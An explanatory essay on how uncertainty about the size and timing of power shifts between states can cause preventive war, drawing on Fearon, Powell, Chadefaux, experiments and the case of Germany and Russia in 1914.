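# Uncertainty about the size and timing of power shifts as a cause of war

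## Why an expected loss of power can lead to war

A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. It may be a full invasion or a single air strike on a weapons plant. This explanation for war dates back at least to Thucydides, who traced the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Political scientists now use the term "power shift" for a change in two states' chances of winning a war against each other. The state whose chances improve is the rising state, and the other is the declining state.

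A declining state has a good chance of winning a war now and a worse chance later, so if war is coming anyway, it does better to fight soon. But the rising state is still weak and would rather not fight, so it has a strong reason to offer concessions to prevent a war. Sometimes it cannot satisfy its rival this way, even when both governments correctly foresee how power will shift.

### The puzzle of costly war

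In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) started from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. He illustrated this with two players in a dispute over $100. Either player can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so any peaceful split that gives each of them more than $30, and thus less than $70, is better for both than fighting.

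This set of splits is the bargaining range. If a state would win a war with probability q, and the war would cost that state a and cost its rival b (as shares of the prize), the range for the state's share runs from q − a to q + b. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so the range exists whenever war costs anything. This result assumes that the states can divide the prize and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake.

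To explain a war, we therefore have to say what kept two governments from a deal that both would have preferred, not just that both expected to gain from fighting. Fearon found two good explanations for why governments fail to reach such a deal.

One is private information, something that one state knows and its rival does not, together with a motive to lie about it. If each player in the $100 quarrel is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a more accurate view of its own army. It could not convince the Russians by announcing this, because they had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining the plan of attack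 would have ruined the plan.

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem: the rising state cannot bind itself now to refrain from using its greater power later. No court or police force stands above states to enforce a promise. A deal that both sides like today may be one that the stronger party will want to tear up tomorrow, and the weaker party can see this coming. (Fearon also allowed, without much conviction, that some prizes might be impossible to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replied that two states could still draw lots for such a prize and save the cost of fighting, so that the real obstacle is again the lack of a binding promise.)

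Powell had another reason for separating the two answers. Learning about an opponent can bring war closer, whereas it should bring a settlement closer if ignorance is the only cause of war. He pointed to Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more confident that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. This is a reason to consider what happens when neither side is in any doubt.

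### A two-period example

Suppose that two states share a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. In each period, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. War ends the bargaining, and the winner takes the whole prize in that period and any later one. Fighting a war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1. The declining state would win with probability 0.7 in the first period and p in the second. Both states know all of this.

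Solving such a game means working backward from the second period, when a war would give the declining state p − 0.1. The rising state therefore offers exactly that (or nothing, if p is below 0.1). The declining state, having lost power, gets a poor settlement, but there is no war in this period.

In the first period, war gives the declining state a 0.7 chance of a prize worth 2, minus the cost of fighting, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. Peace gives it whatever the rising state hands over in that period, which cannot exceed 1, plus p − 0.1 later. Peace is therefore worth at most 0.9 + p. If p is below 0.4, this is less than 1.3, and the declining state attacks even if the rising state offers it the entire prize in the first period.

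| Declining state's chance of winning later (p) | Its share later, under peace | Share it needs today to stay at peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (no shift) | 0.6 | 0.7 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Peace, just |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | War |

The commitment problem appears in the last row, where p is 0.2. War gives the declining state 1.3 and the rising state 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5, a total of 1.8 out of a possible 2. Both would do better if the declining state had the whole prize today and 0.4 of it tomorrow, which would give it 1.4 and the rising state 0.6. But tomorrow the rising state will need to give up only 0.1 to avoid a fight, so it will not keep a promise to give up 0.4. Both sides know this, so the declining state expects at most 1.1 from peace and goes to war.

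The cost of war drops out of the threshold because the declining state bears it either way. If it fights now, it loses 0.1 directly, and if it waits, the rising state pushes the later settlement down by the same 0.1. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) derives the general rule for a game of this form. When states value the two periods equally, war follows if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles. Here that chance starts at 0.3, so the threshold is 0.6, which leaves the declining state a 0.4 chance of winning. Only a cost of 0.4 or more would change the result, because war now would then be worth no more than the prize that the rising state can hand over today.

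In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students in Nanjing play a similar game for money. In each of two stages, the rising player offered the declining player a share of 10 tokens. A fight cost each player 5 tokens, and the winner took 20. In the main version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 to 30 per cent, so fighting at once was worth 11 tokens on average, more than the 10 that the rising player could hand over in the first stage. Declining players attacked in 56.6 per cent of cases. The rate was 41.0 per cent when the starting chance was 70 per cent, which made an immediate fight worth only 9 tokens, and 44.3 per cent when the starting chance was still 80 per cent but the rising player's promise about the second stage was binding.

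These differences are in the direction the theory predicts but smaller, since the theory predicts war every time in the main version and never in the other two. Many declining players reasonably chose 10 certain tokens over a gamble worth 11 on average. Others rejected offers that should have satisfied them. The experiment supports the theory's logic as one of several influences on the decision to fight. Very high fighting costs nearly eliminated preventive attacks, as long as the rising player offered as much as it could in the first stage.

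### How large, and how fast

The threshold of 0.4 applies when the rising state sets the terms in the second period. If the declining state set them instead, it would claim p + 0.1, the most its rival would accept, and would attack in the first period only if p were below 0.2. When p is between 0.2 and 0.4, the declining state therefore attacks only if the rising state will set the later terms.

Powell gave a condition for war that does not depend on such details. The bargaining surplus, the amount that peace saves, is everything there is to divide minus what the two states could each secure by fighting now. War is certain to break out at some point if the rising state's value of fighting grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next. In the example, the surplus is 2 − 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. The rising state's value of fighting goes from 0.5 now to 0.9 − p later, a gain of 0.4 − p,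 which exceeds 0.2 when p is below 0.2. The cost of war matters a great deal under this stricter test. If war cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, no fall in p would be large enough to meet the condition.

The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size, because the condition compares the surplus with the shift in a single period. In Powell's main version, which has no last period, war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize. If the states are patient, war follows when the rising state's chance of winning jumps by more than d/(1 − d) in one period. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, this threshold is just over 11 percentage points. A shift of 40 points in one period meets the condition, but the same shift in four equal steps does not, because each step is small enough for the rising state to offset with concessions at the time.

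Fearon's earlier version requires a much smaller shift in power. It treats the loss from war as fixed and suffered only once, while the prize brings benefits forever. For patient states, the loss is therefore negligible compared with the future benefits, and almost any lasting shift can lead to war. Powell's assumption seems more natural for a war that wrecks cities or industries, but it also makes the theory harder to apply to actual wars. Powell conceded this in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. He granted that the condition seems to require a very large shift, that states can offset part of a shift by spending more on arms, and that the importance of the mechanism in real conflicts is an open question.

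Another weakness, raised in *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007), is that the theory does not specify how fighting removes the commitment problem that caused it. The two-period example assumes that victory removes the problem, since the loser gets nothing ever again. But a rival set back two years by a limited strike still exists and may still rise.

Fearon applied this mechanism to Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, above all because a stronger Russia could threaten the stability of their ally Austria-Hungary through its actions in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon judged that such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Yet early in the crisis, German leaders also seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia, and a government already set on war would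 not have hoped for that. Fearon concluded that the fear of decline made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but was not a sufficient cause by itself.

### Preventive and preemptive war

Preemptive and preventive wars have different motives, though newspapers and governments often use the words interchangeably. A state fights a preemptive war because it expects an attack very soon and wants the advantage of moving first. It fights a preventive war because it expects its rival to grow stronger, even if it doesn't believe the rival means to attack. In the two-period example, the rising state never attacks anyone. As Fearon put it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept. The difference also matters morally. Abbink and colleagues note that the philosopher Michael Walzer could defend preemptive war as a form of self-defence, but that a state that attacks a rival only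 because of its capability has no such defence.

A first-strike advantage can cause war by leaving no division of the prize that both sides prefer to attacking. Suppose that a state would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first and 0.4 if its rival did, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. The state then needs at least 0.55 of the prize to refrain from attacking. Its rival, which would win with probability 0.6 by striking first, needs at least 0.5. These shares add up to more than 1, so any division gives at least one side a reason to attack. Fearon doubted that this often causes wars on its own, because European leaders in July 1914 had been at peace for years with the same weapons and the same belief in the advantage of striking first. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages make other bargaining problems worse by narrowing the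 range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

Powell showed that preemptive and preventive wars have the same underlying cause, an expected loss of power. A state that negotiates when it could have struck first gives its rival the chance to do so, which immediately shifts power to the rival. In practice, the two kinds of war differ in how soon the state expects the shift, which is hours or days away in a preemptive crisis but may be years away in a preventive war.

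### Growth and arming

Power shifts also differ in their causes. Some arise from economic growth or political development. For example, one state's economy may grow faster than its neighbour's, and its military strength then increases whether or not anyone planned it. Other shifts happen because a government decides to arm, which it could also choose not to do.

States can often bargain over the sources of their power, which is a serious difficulty for the theory. Suppose that p will fall to 0.2 because the rising state is building missiles. That state could cancel enough of them to keep p at 0.4 and hand over the whole prize today. It would still collect 0.7 tomorrow, compared with the 0.5 it can expect from a war. Chadefaux proved that in the two-period game, if states can bargain over the sources of their power as well as over the prize, no shift leads to war, however large or rapid. The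 Cuban missile crisis ended with a bargain over the missiles themselves, and states have often set up demilitarised zones or pulled troops back from a border. Fearon had already noticed that the old European custom of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory allowed others to gain some too, makes sense as a way of avoiding preventive attack.

Chadefaux concluded that when a shift does lead to war, bargaining over power must have been impossible or too burdensome. This is easy to believe when the shift comes from economic growth, because a government can scrap a missile but can hardly hand over half of its future industry, and few governments would survive the attempt. When the shift comes from arming, there must be some further reason why the rising state did not hold back. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) offer one by assuming that the state can arm in ways its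 rival may fail to detect.

That possibility contradicts the example's assumption that both states know p and know that the change will come in the next period. Under that assumption, the declining state can compare 1.3 with 0.9 + p and be sure which is larger. The rising state can make the same calculation and offer exactly enough to prevent war, if it has enough to offer. Governments seldom know how much a rival's strength will change or when.

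## When neither side knows how large the shift will be

The simplest way to relax this assumption is to suppose shared uncertainty, in which neither state knows more than the other about the coming shift. The rising state's own ministers cannot tell whether a new weapon will work or how long an economic boom will last. Both governments attach the same probabilities to the possible outcomes, so neither has information to hide from the other. Here the date of the shift is fixed and only its size is uncertain, because uncertain dates raise separate problems.

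### Why only the average counts

In the two-period example, the declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Suppose its later chance of winning, p, is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.1, and both states find out which only when the second period begins. To avoid a war then, the rising state will have to offer 0.5 if p is 0.6 and nothing if p is 0.1. The declining state therefore expects 0.25 from the second period. Even if it received all of today's prize, peace would be worth only 1.25 to it, compared with 1.3 for war, so it attacks.

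In half of cases, the shift would have been a fall from 0.7 to 0.6, which the rising state could have offset with concessions, and both sides would have been better off without the war. The declining state still made no error. It judged the odds correctly and fought because of what might have happened in the other half of cases.

Suppose instead that p will be 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 0.1 with probability 0.2. The declining state now expects a later share of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the rising state can keep the peace by handing over 0.98 of today's prize. There is a one in five chance that the large shift happens and the declining state gets only 0.98 in total, compared with 1.3 from war. It accepts that risk because peace is no worse than war on average.

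| Possible values of p | Average p | Most that peace can give | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 for certain | 0.35 | 1.25 | War |
| 0.6 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.35 | 1.25 | War |
| 0.5 (80%) or 0.1 (20%) | 0.42 | 1.32 | Peace |
| 0.7 or 0, equally likely | 0.35 | 1.30 | Peace, just |

The first two rows give the same result because they have the same expected shift, which is the average of the possible shifts, each weighted by its probability. A state is risk-neutral if it is indifferent between a gamble and getting the gamble's average for certain. When both states are risk-neutral and learn nothing by waiting, only the expected shift matters. In this example, the declining state attacks if it expects to lose more than 0.3 of its chance of winning, however widely the possible shifts vary.

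The last row is a small exception. When p is 0, the declining state would lose any later war and suffer damage from fighting it, so it doesn't fight, and its share cannot fall below zero. This limits its losses in the worst outcomes, so a very wide spread makes peace slightly more attractive than the average suggests.

The result is a special case of a more general one. Powell (2004) stated the commitment problem as a condition on stochastic games, in which chance helps decide what situation the players face next. The condition covers wars between states, coups and secessionist civil wars. In all of them, the players compare what they can secure by force today with the average of what may follow.

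### Learning before the shift is complete

Waiting has an added value if the declining state will learn more about the shift while it can still act. We can show this by adding an earlier period to the example, with its own prize worth 1. The declining state's chance of winning is 0.7 in the first period and 0.68 in the second. In the third it will be 0.6 or 0.1, with equal probability.

Fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.0 to the declining state. Fighting in the second period is worth 0.68 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.26, plus its share of the first period's prize. The rising state can therefore delay war by giving it 0.74 of that prize. If the two states have learned nothing new by the second period, peace is worth at most 1.25 to the declining state, so it attacks. If they have learned the size of the shift by then, it attacks only when the shift is large, because peace is worth up to 1.5 when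 they know the shift is small. Learning in time therefore halves the chance of war.

Learning the size of the shift can also start a war. With the other set of odds (0.5 with probability 0.8, and 0.1 otherwise), two states that don't know it remain at peace in the second period, because peace is worth up to 1.32. If they learn it, there is a one-in-five chance that the shift is too large for any concession to cover, and then they fight. Learning thus lowers the risk of war when the expected shift is large enough to cause one, and raises it when the expected shift is small.

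### Caution and the worst case

Few governments judge war only by its average payoff. In the first example, an attack leaves the declining state with 1.9 if it wins and −0.1 if it loses, and it loses three times in ten. Peace leaves it with 1.5 or 1.0 if it receives all of today's prize. War is better by 0.05 on average, but even a mildly risk-averse leader would reject it. If that leader would accept a certain payoff of 1 instead of war, the rising state can always prevent an attack by giving up today's prize, no matter what happens later. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, argue that states do on average behave this way, and become more cautious as the outcome of a war becomes harder to predict.

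Caution can also favour attacking. Given the second set of odds, a planner who prepares for the worst case would ignore the four chances in five of a moderate shift and act as though p will be 0.1. Peace then seems to be worth 1.0 and war 1.3, so the planner attacks where a risk-neutral state would not. But this planner has assumed the worst only about peace. The worst case of a war is defeat, which leaves the declining state with −0.1. The inconsistency may be partly excusable, since a general staff can count today's armies but can only guess at future ones. Still, worst-case planning favours preventive war only when the planner is more pessimistic about the rival's growth than about the fighting.

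In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, Taylor (2024) shows that the worst case can matter even to risk-neutral players. In Taylor's model, a government proposes how to divide a country's resources with a rebel group. The rebels then become stronger or weaker at random, both sides observe the change, and either can reject the division and fight. War destroys part of the resources, and the winner takes the rest.

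Suppose war destroys 30 per cent of what is at stake and the two sides begin equally strong. Each side will not fight if its share is at least 0.7 times its chance of winning. If the largest possible shock would raise the favoured side's chance to 0.65, each side needs a share of 0.455 to keep it from fighting whatever the shock, so an equal split guarantees peace. If it would raise that chance to 0.75, each needs 0.525. Those shares add up to 1.05, more than the whole, so no division can guarantee peace, even though the average shock is zero.

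A government may choose to risk war well before that point. Suppose it begins much stronger than the rebels, who would win only 12 per cent of the time without a shock, and that every size of shock within the possible range is equally likely. If shocks could move the rebels' chance of winning to anything between 5 and 27 per cent, the government does best to offer them 19 per cent of the resources, which satisfies them whatever the shock. If the range widens to between 3 and 38 per cent, satisfying them in every case would take about 27 per cent. The government then does better to offer about 17 per cent and accept a slightly more than one-in-five risk of war. A little uncertainty therefore raises the rebels' offer, but the offer falls when uncertainty is large enough that the government prefers to risk war.

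Taylor's result differs from the average-shift result because of the order of events. In the two-period example, the rising state makes a fresh offer once both sides know p, so it never concedes more than the actual balance of power requires. Taylor's government must choose its offer before the shift is known and cannot revise it. Taylor acknowledges that this ban on renegotiation helps cause war in the model. The assumption suits conflicts in which talks are hard to arrange or settlements, such as a border treaty, are hard to reopen. It fits two governments in constant contact less well. The war in the model is also not preventive, because the rebels attack after chance has made them stronger. But in preventive war too, the spread of possible shifts begins to matter when states cannot adjust their bargains afterwards.

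### How states estimate a rival's future strength

The examples so far give both states a list of possible shifts with exact probabilities. Real governments have to estimate these from what they can observe. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub build this process into a model of war. States in the model estimate the coming shift from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, account for how uncertain their estimate is, and revise it as new information comes in.

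Their main target is the "window of opportunity", in which a sudden shock gives one state an advantage that it may be tempted to use. Here, a state that expects to lose such an advantage is a declining state. Suppose a windfall has just raised its chance of winning from 0.35 to 0.7. If it knows that its chance will drop back to 0.35 in the next period, peace is worth at most 1.25 and it attacks. But if it doesn't know whether the windfall will last, and gives equal weight to its past and present strength, it expects a chance of 0.525 in the next period. Peace is then worth up to 1.425, and the rising state can satisfy it with less than all of today's prize.

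This illustrates how a model with known shifts can predict too many wars. Such a model assumes the state fully foresaw the change that later occurred, but a state that relies on the record may expect a much milder one. Here, peace comes only from the milder estimate, not from the spread of possibilities around it. *Peaceful Uncertainty* also attributes peace to the spread itself and to constant updating. The average-shift result suggests that these would matter because a state may be cautious or may expect to learn something useful before the shift is complete. Estimation could in principle also make war more likely, if a government mistook a temporary setback for the start of a long decline.

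Commitment problems still cause war in Bas and Schub's model, though less often than in earlier models. They tested the model on power shifts and interstate wars and found support for it. They think the result applies to the spread of nuclear weapons, where a sudden change in the balance of power might seem to require immediate action.

In an older argument, Kim and Morrow reached a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption, that states anticipate the shift. They reasoned that states then grant the rising state's demands as its power grows, so grievances never accumulate into a cause of major war. The two arguments are compatible as long as the foreseen shift is gradual, because concessions can then keep up with it. Foresight is dangerous when everyone foresees a large and sudden shift.

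All of this assumes that governments recognize how uncertain they are. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that leaders and their advisers often treat their information as more precise than it is. According to Schub, this happens most often when a government makes its military estimates without the people who run its diplomacy, and when its leaders have never been in combat. Certainty makes peace more likely when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when it doesn't. An overconfident government would see no reason to wait for more information, because it believes it already knows how large the shift will be.

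### Tests on past wars

A statistical test of these ideas needs a measure of what leaders expected, which no dataset records directly. One shortcut is to use the shift that actually followed, as the online textbook chapter *Commitment Problems* does with pairs of countries between 1816 and 2010. This assumes that leaders have perfect foresight, an assumption that *Peaceful Uncertainty* rejects. A war also changes the later balance of power, so the measured shift may be a result of the war it is supposed to explain.

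Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to measure expectations of future power. They built a statistical model to forecast states' power and compared the risk of war with those forecasts instead of the eventual outcome, which avoids assuming that leaders knew how power would actually shift. They found that the better a state's forecast chances of winning a future war, the greater its risk of being attacked, as the commitment problem predicts.

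In *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty* (2024), the political scientist Haonan Dong estimated how uncertain a state's future military power would have looked at the time, and used this to calculate the uncertainty around each expected power shift. Large expected shifts made war more likely, but this effect weakened as the uncertainty around them grew. A researcher who looks only at the expected shift would therefore overestimate the danger of war in some cases and underestimate it in others.

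Dong's finding suggests that governments facing an unclear shift tend to hold back, either from caution or because they hope to know more soon. The spread should have made no difference if states were risk-neutral and learned nothing by waiting. The finding also counts against the idea that governments generally plan for the worst case, since a wide spread would then be more likely to provoke them.

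Measurement error could also explain this pattern. When future power is hard to forecast, a researcher's estimate of it is a poorer guide to what leaders believed at the time. A poorly measured cause usually appears weaker in the data than it is. The effect of expected shifts could therefore seem to fade as uncertainty grows, even if leaders ignored the uncertainty.

The data do not include leaders' beliefs about power. The political scientist Jack Levy sums up the preventive motive as "better now than later", and that motive depends on the decline that leaders anticipate. A forecast from past capabilities describes what a well-informed statistician might have expected. Leaders also had intelligence reports, prejudices and rivals within their own governments, and they may have been quite sure of the future even where the forecast was uncertain. The data also cannot show why a war happened.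 A declining state might attack over territory or because it wrongly believed that victory would be easy, and the case would still count in favour of the theory. If the rising state prevented an attack by making concessions, the dataset would record the year only as peaceful.

### Experiments on shifting power

An experiment can control what people believe about the size of the shift. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley gave 1,372 Americans a story about a fictional island that the United States shares with another country. The other country wants a small part of the American territory and is likely to become either slightly or much more powerful. Respondents had to accept the proposal or reject it and start a conflict. They rejected it significantly more often when they expected a large shift. This effect disappeared when the story added that both countries would publicly agree to the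 new division, even though nothing could enforce the agreement.

In their written explanations, many respondents said without prompting that the United States should act while it was still the stronger side. This was the most common theme, but others wrote about the deaths and expense of using force, or wanted to find an alternative to it.

A second group of 1,388 people read a story in which the United States was the rising state. Most did not want to use its new strength to take more land. Tingley had to add that many Americans were unhappy with the existing division, because without this detail respondents showed no willingness to revise it. In Nanjing, by contrast, Abbink and colleagues found that rising players who reached the second stage of the main version offered an average of only 0.47 tokens out of 10. The gap probably reflects the setting, since people have more reason to take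 what they can in a game with a cash prize than in a survey about their own country. This difference matters for the theory because a declining state has less to fear from a rival that would not exploit its new strength.

The Nanjing results also support the theory more clearly when we consider the rising player's offer. When that player gave up all 10 tokens in the first stage, declining players still attacked in 46.8 per cent of cases if the announced loss of power was large, compared with 25.1 per cent if the loss was small enough for the offer to cover. Players fought less often when they could exchange messages beforehand or when the same two players met repeatedly. Players' plans for the second stage had no measurable effect on their opponents' choices unless the plans were binding.

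The researchers in both studies varied the size of the shift but not how uncertain it was. Tingley's respondents had only a vague forecast, while the students in Nanjing knew the exact odds. We therefore can't tell from either study whether people respond only to the average shift or also to the spread around it.

### Germany and Russia in 1914

Germany before the First World War is the standard historical example of a declining state, and its fear of Russia shows how a government can turn an uncertain forecast into a firm belief. The historian Fritz Fischer describes in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* how the growth of the French and Russian armies shook German confidence. The Russian army was due to reach its maximum peacetime strength of 2.2 million men in 1917. On 1 June 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, said that Germany was ready and that the sooner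 war came, the better.

Leaders in Berlin expected Germany's enemies to be far superior within two or three years. Schools History's extract *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* traces this forecast from the army to the Kaiser, the chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg and the foreign ministry. In one version, the Russians were not yet ready and would not strike, but the danger would be much greater in two years. According to Schools History's *Van Evera on beliefs about threats to German independence (pre-1914)*, Bethmann Hollweg is supposed to have wondered in private whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway.

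Some of this rested on solid evidence. A foreign general staff can follow an army's planned size and the date it is due to reach it. It is much harder to infer the chance of winning a war from the number of soldiers, and the German army's own assessments gave reasons for doubt. According to Lambi, the army thought that Russian troops lacked confidence and that the French army suffered from poor morale and weak training during its change to a three-year term of service. It also considered German artillery and rifles better than those of both opponents. The French problems might well pass, but a larger Russian army would not necessarily be more confident. A forecast that accounted for these doubts would have given a range of outcomes, some of them quite tolerable for Germany.

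No one can know how accurate the forecast was, because the war interrupted the predicted growth. In 1917, the year the Russian army was supposed to reach full strength, revolution overthrew the tsar and Russia's war effort fell apart. This shows that the Russian state was fragile under the strain of a long war, but not what the army would have been like after three more years of peace.

The General Staff also had a record of such warnings. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* notes that the elder Moltke had asked for a preventive war in 1875 and 1887, and that Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief of the General Staff, did so in 1905. Political leaders refused each time, and Germany was still a great power in 1914. A government estimating its future from past experience, as in Bas and Schub's model, would have had grounds to discount the last warning,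 although the earlier ones do not prove that it was false.

Berlin's view of its present strength also fits the simplest version of the theory poorly. In the conversation that Ferguson quotes, the case for preventive war was that Germany could still "more or less pass the test". That sounds like less than a 0.7 chance of victory. In the two-period example, a state with an even chance of winning never attacks, because war is worth 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 and its rival can immediately offer it more than that. The theory fits Germany better in the version with no last period, where a sudden shift of little more than 11 percentage points can be enough to cause war if war destroys a tenth of the prize. Even that figure is too low for a European war. Since 1913, when the younger Moltke cancelled the plan for a large deployment in the east, Germany had been unable to fight Russia without first attacking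 France. A war against both would destroy far more than a war against Russia alone, so the shift needed to justify it was larger.

The decision is hard to explain as a calculation based on the average shift. It looks more like the lopsided worst-case planning described above, in which German leaders assumed the worst about Russia's growth but not about a war in 1914. Schub's account of false certainty may also apply, because the estimates came from soldiers, but we cannot tell from the surviving remarks how much doubt these men kept to themselves.

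Historians disagree about how much the fear mattered. Fischer thought that preventive war was gaining appeal, particularly in military circles, but as part of a policy whose lasting aim was to expand German power. Lambi argues that the army had been calling for such a war since 1912 and that the crisis of 1914 gave it the opportunity. This suggests that the forecast made the army eager for war, while the timing depended on events in the Balkans. An article in Military Strategy Magazine is more sceptical that fear of losing the arms race drove Germany's decisions, and focuses on the strategies the great powers had adopted as the cause. Fearon takes a position between these views, judging that the fear contributed to the war but was not enough on its own to cause it.

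The historian Marc Trachtenberg accepted that Germany fought a preventive war in 1914 but denied that this made it chiefly responsible. According to a review for H-Diplo/ISSF, he found much the same thinking among Russian and French leaders. If so, the war is not a very good example of shared uncertainty, because two opponents with the same information and the same estimates cannot both expect the balance to move against them over the same period. At least one side would have had to be wrong about where power was heading, or know something the other did not.

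## When the rising state knows more than its rival

The rising state is the one most likely to have extra knowledge of a coming shift in power. Its ministers see the budgets, failed tests and production schedules, while foreign governments see only what their diplomats and spies can collect. If the rising state has private information about the size of the shift, it knows how much stronger it will become, while its rival knows only the possible sizes and their odds. The rival still knows that a shift is coming, which it may not know if a weapons programme is secret.

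Both states would benefit if a rising state that expects a small shift could say so and be believed. But a state that expects a large shift would make the same claim.

### Why a statement changes nothing

In the two-period example, the declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Suppose its chance of winning in the second period, p, will be either 0.5 (a small shift) or 0.2 (a large one). We call the rising state harmless in the first case and dangerous in the second. Only the rising state knows which it is until the second period begins, when its rival finds out. If the declining state knew its rival was harmless, it would accept 0.9 of today's prize and stay at peace. If it knew its rival was dangerous, it would attack whatever the offer.

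A dangerous state therefore gains a lot by passing for a harmless one. It keeps 0.1 of today's prize and 0.9 of tomorrow's, for a total of 1.0, while war would give it only 0.5. Both kinds of state will claim that the shift is small, so the rival learns nothing from the claim.

Fearon proved a similar result for a state that announces which of its interests it would fight for. If the state risks and gives up nothing by making the announcement, its rival makes the same demand whatever it hears, because any state would choose the words that led to the smallest demand. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the head of the German Foreign Office had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. It concerned Russia's willingness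 to fight rather than its future strength, but German leaders discounted it for the same reason, knowing that Russia would have said this even if it had been bluffing.

The declining state has only its prior, the probability it gave to each possibility before it heard anything. If r is the probability it gives to a large shift, it expects a share of 0.4 − 0.3r tomorrow, so peace is worth at most 1.4 − 0.3r. This is less than 1.3, the value of war, when r is above one third.

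| Probability of a large shift (r) | Share needed today for peace | Result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Peace | Nothing |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | Peace | The rival is dangerous one time in five |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | Peace, just | The rival is dangerous one time in three |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | War | The rival is harmless half the time |

The declining state would follow the same rule if neither side knew p, since only the average matters to it. But here the rising state knows p, so when r is 0.5, a harmless rising state can see that it is about to suffer a pointless war. It gets 0.5 in total, but would get 0.7 if its rival believed it was harmless. The declining state gets 1.3 either way, because the rising state would never have offered it more than was needed to avoid war. In this example, the harmless rising state therefore bears the whole loss from its rival's disbelief and has the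 strongest reason to look for proof that it is harmless.

### Why concessions do not separate the two

Actions usually convince people better than words, but in this example a harmless state can't prove it is harmless by making a generous concession, because the dangerous state can bear to give up more.

A harmless state will keep 0.6 of tomorrow's prize if it avoids war now, and war is worth 0.5 to it. To be believed, it would give up all of today's prize and up to 0.1 more. A dangerous state will keep 0.9 tomorrow, so it would give up all of today's prize and up to 0.4 more. A dangerous state would therefore make any sacrifice that a harmless one would. If a rising state offered a sacrifice worth 1.3, it would have to be dangerous, because a harmless one would rather fight.

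This illustration is not a complete game, which would also have to specify what the declining state concludes from an unexpected offer. But the problem is general, because a state that expects to gain more from the second period will give up more to reach it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply similar reasoning to a country that might gain overwhelming power from advanced AI. An aggressive government would have so much to gain that it would make the sacrifices needed to appear restrained while it waited.

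A sacrifice can distinguish the two kinds of rising state if the state gives up more when the coming shift is larger. Suppose the rising state limits its forces so that p can never fall below 0.4. A harmless state loses nothing by this, because its rival's chance will be 0.5 anyway. A dangerous state would keep 0.7 tomorrow instead of 0.9. It may still accept the limit, since this is better than war, but the limit makes it harmless. This is a form of the bargaining over power that Chadefaux described, and it works even if the declining state never learns which kind of rival it had, as long as it can see that the limit is real.

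A penalty that applies only if the shift turns out to be large, a kind of signal political scientists call "tying hands", would have a similar effect. A harmless state would lose nothing by accepting it. In the example, a dangerous state gains 0.5 by passing for harmless, so only a penalty above 0.5 would deter it. To enforce that penalty, someone would have to collect more than half of a period's prize from a state that had just become much stronger. Governments often rely instead on the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough when the gains are very large, partly because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their country benefits.

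The best evidence is the kind a rising state cannot easily fake, such as the number of its missile sites, the capacity of its railways or the findings of foreign inspectors. Some evidence is too valuable to show. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, give the example of battle plans, which might persuade the likely loser to concede but would lose their military value once seen. That state might not believe the plans anyway, knowing that no one has an incentive to reveal real ones. Similarly, a demonstration convincing enough to show a new weapon's limits may also show an enemy how to defeat it.

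### When states hide their strength and when they exaggerate it

The rising state in the example understates its future power because its rival can still attack. If the rival could no longer prevent or limit the shift, the rising state would prefer to exaggerate it to win larger concessions. According to Fearon, states exaggerate their strength or willingness to fight to deter challenges and obtain better terms. They conceal their strength when revealing it would make them vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack, and they may hide their willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

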